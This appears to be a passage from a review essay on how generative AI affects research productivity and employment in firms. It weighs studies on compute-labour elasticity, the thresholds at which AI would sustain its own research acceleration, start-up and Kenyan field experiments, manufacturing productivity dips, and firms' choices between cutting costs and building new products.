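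Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the newest models, so when those models become ten times as large, each experiment needs ten times as much computing power. They therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-full-size experiments that a laboratory can run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. A value of zero would mean that more thinking without more experiments brings no progress.

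The two versions disagree because computing became far cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing even though its relative price fell, as they would if computing and labor were substitutes. But a growing share of spending on experiments indicates that experiments and labor are complements, because experiments became more expensive relative to wages.

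The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption holds the number of experiments constant, so the result depends only on how headcounts changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumption could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

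METR's result is some evidence against an elasticity near zero. If AI mostly supplies extra thinking and has caused most of a doubling, then extra thinking must help even without extra machines. But AI can also get more experiments out of the same machines, as Claude did when it made training code run 52 times as fast, and that would speed up research even if the elasticity were zero.

Neither estimate shows whether AI replaces researchers, because both measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, not whether AI can do all of a researcher's tasks. Whitfill and Wu's model counts an AI that matches a researcher as more labour. If labour and computing power are substitutes, a laboratory gains a lot from cheap AI researchers. If they are complements, it soon has more ideas than it can test and spends its money on chips. In both cases, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model,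 human researchers are protected from replacement only while AI cannot do some of their tasks.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without more people or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, which makes researchers more productive, which leads to further improvements in the algorithms. The outcome depends on the product of the strengths of these three links. If the product is 0.6, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total never exceeds 2.5%. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

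Cunningham and colleagues calibrated this condition with the public version of the Epoch index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point multiplies productivity by about four, and a 9% gain by about 2.4. By this estimate, AI developers were still below the threshold in September 2026, though they think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

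The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, so errors in those reports affect it. Suppose models gained 16 points (an invented figure) over some period and engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. That works out to 9% a point, compounded. If the true speed-up was twofold, the gain was about 4% a point, and if it was twelvefold, about 17%, which is above the threshold.

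The doubling METR published two months later is consistent with the calibration, because AI can make research go twice as fast without each gain producing a larger one. Gains may also come in spurts if AI helps with only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, AI that cuts one to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55, but it can then save at most 5 more until somebody improves the other process.

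Below the threshold, a laboratory has to keep adding people or chips to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while AI was starting to write their code. Investors' money paid for much of that hiring, so this growth does not prove that AI raised the demand for researchers, but it does show that a firm can hand over much of its coding to AI and keep hiring. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if all the work could be automated, slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing it.

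### Design teams and supervisors

Few firms resemble an AI developer, and in ordinary product teams the division of work between people and AI looks much less dramatic. In *Generative AI can boost innovation*, Grange, Ringeval and colleagues followed design sprints at three organisations. In a design sprint, a facilitator guides five to seven employees from different departments through a few days of defining a problem and then building and testing a solution. Here the facilitator used ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E 3 and Uizard, which drafts screen designs.

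When the teams were looking for ideas, AI gave them starting points and turned half-formed suggestions into text that everyone could discuss. Grange and colleagues found little value in the AI's own ideas. AI helped more later, when people were tired and had to choose, by summarising, comparing and ranking the options. The team checked its output and made the decision. One participant said that the team would have rejected a choice that came from AI alone, because "we are the employees who will execute the final solution".

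At the level of the team, AI assisted people rather than replacing them, since each sprint still needed the same five to seven people. But AI also did some of the synthesis that a facilitator or team member would otherwise have done. The facilitator thought it could technically automate most of the process, but that people would then lose the sense that the problem was theirs. Grange and colleagues conclude that AI boosts innovation only when people are in control, but their evidence doesn't show that human control is necessary, because they describe no sprint in which AI was in control. The teams' use of AI at the end is also a concern, because tired people who read an AI's ranking may follow it more than they realise, as the evaluators in the health contest did with AI recommendations.

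Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, looked at more firms in less detail. Their MIT group interviewed managers, technical leaders and workers at more than 20 companies in health care and life sciences, retail, finance and manufacturing. The companies mostly used generative AI on three problems:

- Simple tasks pile up and keep people from more valuable work.
- Someone needs the views of several experts, and AI predicts what each would have said from what they produced in the past.
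- A newcomer has to do complex work in an unfamiliar field.

At the stain firm, a product manager with the second problem might ask AI what the chemist, the lawyer and the packaging designer would object to, instead of asking them. This would assist the manager and replace three short conversations. Boston Consulting Group's consultants faced the third problem when they did data science with ChatGPT.

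Across these uses, Armstrong and Shah found that professional and technical workers were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. They compare this to machinists, who once operated mills by hand and now oversee mills that follow a computer program. Supervisory jobs vary in quality. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less. An analyst who spends the day approving AI summaries would have a job closer to the factory worker's.

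Google helped fund Armstrong and Shah's research, which sampled large employers that had chosen to experiment with generative AI. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent evidence that the technology raises or lowers the skill that jobs require. Some applications let less experienced people do a task, while others required as much expertise as before or more. The most mature projects addressed a problem that the company already had, combined generative AI with other technology, and often depended on advice from experts who knew the process well. The researchers attribute much of the variation to employers, who had considerable freedom to decide what the tools would do and which tasks to leave to people.

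## What separates firms where AI replaces from firms where it assists

Payroll and payment records show that some firms hire after adopting AI and others hire less, but the records seldom show how each firm used its tools. An experiment that gives many firms the same tools can help explain why results differ, because it rules out the tools as the cause. One such experiment, with start-ups from around the world, found large gains from knowing where to use AI. Another, which gave AI advice to small businesses in Kenya, found no detectable gain on average.

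### Start-ups that saw how others had reorganised

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning report on 515 start-ups that joined an online accelerator run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. The typical team had four people. Just over half had customers, and about a third had revenue. Every firm received about $25,000 in computing credits and software from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week.

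The researchers randomly chose 255 firms to spend an extra hour a week on case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on ordinary start-up advice, such as how to test an idea on customers. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes several of the cases. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager used AI to release features that had previously also needed a designer, an engineer and a tester. Ryz Labs built the same idea in three ways at once, showed users the best version and rebuilt it during the call. FazeShift automated all eight steps of collecting payment on invoices, so people handled only the exceptions.

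| Outcome | Firms that saw the cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The additional uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Firms that saw the cases and firms that didn't used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, which suggests that firms find those uses without help. The extra tasks were internal, such as building prototypes and financial models. Firms that saw the cases did not meet more customers or investors than the others.

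Kim, Kim and Koning call the obstacle the mapping problem: a firm has to discover where in its work AI creates value. People tend to look for uses close to what they already do, which only moves the bottleneck to the next step. A firm gains more if it also changes the neighbouring steps. As evidence, the researchers report that firms with the same tools and training got very different results, and that founders with a technical background gained no more than the rest.

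However, the workshops also explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across the firm, according to the preregistered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). Founders reported their own progress every week, and those who received this encouragement may have been keener to list new uses. Two people independently checked whether each listed use was valid, which limits the problem. Revenue is harder to exaggerate by accident. But the revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, about 25 of the 255, so a typical founder should expect much less than a doubling.

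The researchers also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. That figure attributes the whole gain to the 2.7 extra uses (1.26^2.7 ≈ 1.9). It is right only if the workshops raised revenue solely by leading firms to more uses of AI. If a founder also learned from Ryz Labs to show customers several versions of a product, some of the gain came from better testing.

The result on labour needs the most care because the plan measured demand by the roles founders expected to advertise, so it concerns intended hiring, not payrolls. Nobody seems to have lost a job as a result of the workshops. But if a firm earns nearly twice as much and wants no more people, it uses about half as much labour for each dollar of sales. If AI replaced anyone, it was the people a growing firm would otherwise have hired. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms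 are Going to Win?*, describes a field-services start-up that turned the work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and collections staff into a chain of AI modules. Another participant went from no revenue to $40,000 without any technical staff. But young software firms can often double their sales without much extra work, so some would not have hired anyway.

It is similarly unclear why founders who saw the cases wanted about $220,000 less from investors. AI may have made their plans cheaper. But one of the cases was Ranger, a software-testing company that had postponed raising money until it had automated much of its service, and some founders may have copied its timing.

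Buteau's *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* points out that a founder can reorganise a tiny company over a weekend, while a large one has established procedures and many people to persuade. The same cases might therefore do less for the stain firm, whose chemists, lawyers and sales staff all have a say in how a product reaches the shops. Ten weeks is also too short to reveal poor work. *The Mapping Problem*, on the blog thinkingaides, reports that the study counted completed tasks without measuring their quality, and that one participant had an AI agent draft plans for clinical trials. Mistakes in such plans could take a year to surface. The researchers plan to check which firms are still operating six months later, which would be a better test.

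### Skill and judgement in Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random group of Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. The published results, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, show no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which could easily go undetected.

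The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs differed in which suggestions they put into practice, not in the quality of their questions or the advice they received. If the assistant suggests a discount, a loan and a new supplier, the owner still has to know which of them suits the shop. AI advice therefore seems to complement judgement, making good managers more valuable. In the Boston Consulting Group shoe exercise, by contrast, GPT-4 helped weaker consultants most. A consultant could score well by handing in much of what the model wrote, whereas a business owner has to deal with the consequences of acting on a suggestion.

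The researchers assigned the generative AI assistant at random, so it caused the changes within each group. They could not do the same with past success, so the experiment does not establish why the groups' results differed. Owners who were already doing well may have had better judgement or more cash to act on good advice. The finding that the groups chose different advice fits both explanations.

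This split did not show up in the start-up experiment, where firms that were ahead at the beginning did not gain more overall. One reason may be that an accelerator screens founders, so even its weakest participants are fairly strong. The experiments also differed in design. Otis and colleagues compared people with and without AI advice, whereas every start-up had AI and only some saw how others used it. Access to AI alone may have done little for the start-ups too, but the experiment had no group without AI to test this.

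### Reorganisation and the early dip

The start-up experiment is the best evidence that reorganising work increases what a firm gains from generative AI. Evidence on the costs comes mostly from factories and older technology. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines US Census surveys of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 with nearly a decade of records on their performance. The surveys predate the spread of chatbots and define AI as systems that learn about their environment and make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

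Plants that used AI were less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues found that productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of AI use, after accounting for many other differences between plants. When they used a method that isolates plants whose adoption depended on whether the site had AI skills, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. They do not think the larger figure applies to digitally advanced firms, which would have adopted AI anyway. Because the estimates are so far apart, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

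The dip reflected real disruption as plants adjusted, not just a quirk of measurement. Plants built up stocks of unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Early adopters then grew faster. Over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth. Researchers would therefore conclude that AI replaces workers if they looked only at the early phase, and the opposite if they looked only at the later one.

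The later growth describes only plants that survived, so total employment could still have fallen. For example, if 100 plants with 100 workers each adopted AI, and five closed while the others grew by 1%, total employment would fall by about 4%. McElheran and colleagues also had no data on individual workers, so they could not tell whether the plants rehired the people they had let go. Their figures cover everyone at a plant and don't separate out engineers or designers.

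Older plants suffered most of the loss. About half of their fall in productivity came with abandoning structured management practices, the routines by which a plant sets targets, tracks problems and fixes them. For example, an old factory that installs a prediction system may stop holding the daily meeting where operators reported faults, and lose what it learned there. Young firms, especially start-ups that aimed to grow, lost less, perhaps because they had fewer routines to disrupt. That would also explain why the accelerator's four-person teams showed no dip within ten weeks.

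It is debatable whether generative AI causes a similar dip in product development. Software firms experienced something like it when code review slowed after AI agents arrived. A chatbot doesn't require new robots, so equipment costs should be smaller, but a design team can lose its routines as easily as a factory can. If marketers at the stain firm start writing technical concepts with AI and stop meeting the chemists, nobody may notice what those meetings contributed until a dye fails.

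### Research and data the firm already has

A firm can make better use of AI if it has a laboratory to test AI's suggestions or years of its own data to inform its questions. If so, firms that use AI should also spend more on research. Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Complement to Other Innovation Activities*, found this pattern among Spanish manufacturers. Firms that used AI in 2018 spent more on research and development in 2022, particularly in-house, and invested more in equipment that incorporates new technology. Large and high-tech firms accounted for most of the effect.

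Arenas Díaz and colleagues interpret AI as a "method of invention", a discovery that makes further discoveries easier. The economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn, which gave breeders a way to produce many new varieties. If AI works like this, each dollar of research yields more, and firms have a reason to spend more on it. Part of that money would pay researchers, though the study measures spending and not staff.

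The study is correlational, and its two survey years make the evidence look stronger than it is. Of the 1,015 firms, 218 used AI in both years, 780 used it in neither, and only ten started and seven stopped. The study therefore almost entirely compares firms that used AI throughout with firms that never did. These groups may have differed in many ways before 2018, so the comparison provides very little evidence about what happens when a firm takes up AI. The definition of AI also includes driverless vehicles and machine vision, and both surveys were too early to capture chatbots.

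Other studies also find that earlier knowledge helps. In a study of European companies, Igna and Venturini found that firms build on their earlier knowledge of information technology when they invent AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review that lists their study, notes that several such studies do not separate generative AI from other kinds. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces the productivity gains from AI to jobs that require AI skills and build up lasting knowledge specific to one firm, which staff acquire by doing the work. In these firms, AI depended at least on the people who taught it how the firm works. A company that only buys chatbot subscriptions may build up much less of this knowledge.

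Better models could weaken this condition. A general model already contains much published chemistry, so a small stain maker without a laboratory can now do some work that used to require one. But it still has no records of its own failed dyes, and a rival that kept such records can give the model information that no other firm has.

### How easily the firm can hire

When AI makes a worker more productive, a firm may want more workers of that kind, but it benefits fully only if it can find them. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, tested this with more than 140,000 American AI patents from 2007 to 2023 and records of people joining and leaving listed companies. They used a language model to sort the patents by what each invention does, such as perceiving, learning or creating.

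Chen and Wang then examined employment in the occupations that each kind of AI affects. Employment rose after inventions concerned with learning, creativity or engagement with users, and fell after inventions concerned with perception, such as recognising images. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient, so some firms get more patents by luck. Chen and Wang used this variation to test whether the patents caused the changes in employment, which is more credible than simply comparing firms.

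Inventions that added jobs raised the firm's productivity, while those that cut jobs lowered its operating and wage costs. Both kinds increased the firm's market value. Job-adding inventions increased it less, or not at all, where the firm had trouble hiring from outside, so a firm that can easily hire chemists has more to gain from a tool that makes chemists more productive. Job-cutting inventions were worth more where layoffs cost the firm less, for example in states that strictly enforce agreements against joining a competitor.

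This last step concerns the firm's incentive, and Chen and Wang do not show that a firm switches from replacing people to assisting them when hiring becomes easier. Examiner leniency does not randomise where a firm is located or how many chemists live nearby, so the link between hiring conditions and value is closer to a correlation than the link between patents and jobs is.

The patents also belong to firms that invent AI, which may use it very differently from firms that buy it. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that data on inventing AI and data on using it can lead to different conclusions. Most of the study period was before ChatGPT, and Chen and Wang attribute the fast growth of their "creativity" category largely to data analysis and machine learning. The result is therefore poor evidence that using AI to generate ideas will lead a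 firm to hire more people for creative work.

### What managers are willing to hand over

A manager may think AI is good at a task and still not let it do the task alone. Colaiacovo and Koning studied this in 2026 with 199 founders of technology start-ups in North America, as Buteau summarises. The firms had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold something that included generative AI. Founders who used generative AI said they would need 55% more employees on average to do the same work without it, or about nine more people in a firm of 16. The median was 17%, and about 30% of founders said they would need nobody extra.

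The founders who had built AI into their firm's workflows thought they would need 91% more employees without it, compared with 24% for those whose staff used it as they pleased. The first group was also more likely to have postponed hiring or reduced headcount, and more likely to have created new roles. Building AI into workflows was therefore associated with both replacement and new work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found a similar link between building AI into workflows and job cuts in the Census data. Both findings are correlations, and the founders' estimates are guesses about how many employees they would need without AI.

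Colaiacovo and Koning also ran an experiment in which they showed some founders optimistic information about how well AI handles customer service and others pessimistic information. Founders shown the optimistic information rated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher and were about 4 points more willing to let AI do the work alone. Founders with the same opinion of AI's ability still differed widely in what they would hand over to it. Most preferred to combine people and AI. On average, they gave a 74% chance of assigning the work to people with AI, 42% to people alone and 39% to AI alone.

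An experiment shows that founders' beliefs about generative AI affect what they say they would delegate to it. The idea that founders also differ in their taste for delegating comes from the variation that beliefs don't explain, which includes the effects of everything else the survey did not measure. For example, a founder who sells to hospitals has good reasons for caution unrelated to temperament. Customer service is also a special case. A founder who would never let AI answer an angry customer may let it draft product concepts, because nobody outside the firm sees the bad ones.

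### Cutting costs or making new products

Firms can use the time AI saves to cut labor costs or to take on more projects, and the choice depends partly on their strategy. In *The AI Value Levers*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schatsky (2026) argues that firms choose to cut labor costs too often. He conducted 30 interviews with executives about 22 applications of generative AI that they believed had helped the business. AI took over tasks that workers had done in 91% of these applications, while only 36% added new products or abilities, though many applications did several things at once.

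When AI took over tasks, the firm's own staff did not always lose their jobs. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used the time it saved on clinical documents to do work it had previously paid outside agencies for. Those agencies lost work, as freelancers did in the payment records. Aprio, an accounting firm, frees up about 20,000 additional hours every four months, roughly the work of 30 full-time employees, and plans to grow without adding people. Envisioning, a small innovation consultancy, now does research so cheaply that it gives it to some clients free and charges for live sessions in which executives discuss it. The head of Outset, which sells AI that interviews consumers, says that customers have tended to do more research since it became cheaper. This is the case in which demand responds strongly to price, and it gives those customers' market researchers more results to interpret.

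Schatsky argues that innovation pays better than cost-cutting. He relies on the study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, in which firms that invested in AI grew by adding products, and on a 2012 study of information technology in general. Neither concerns generative AI. He also cites a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which firms using AI raised revenue per worker more through innovation and new markets than through staff cuts.

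His own interviews cannot settle the question. He chose executives from his professional network, asked only about applications they considered successful, and did not discuss what the applications cost or earned. Firms that pursue new products may also do better because they had more room to grow. A stain maker in a shrinking market that copied their strategy might add products without gaining buyers. For generative AI, then, the claim that an innovation strategy protects jobs rests mainly on reasoning, with some support from correlations.

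A strategy can also lead a firm to lay people off before AI has done any of their work. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, nearly half of its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that the alternative was to cut gradually over months or years as the change happened. Schatsky advises against such early cuts because a firm may need the departing employees' knowledge to find out where AI is useful.
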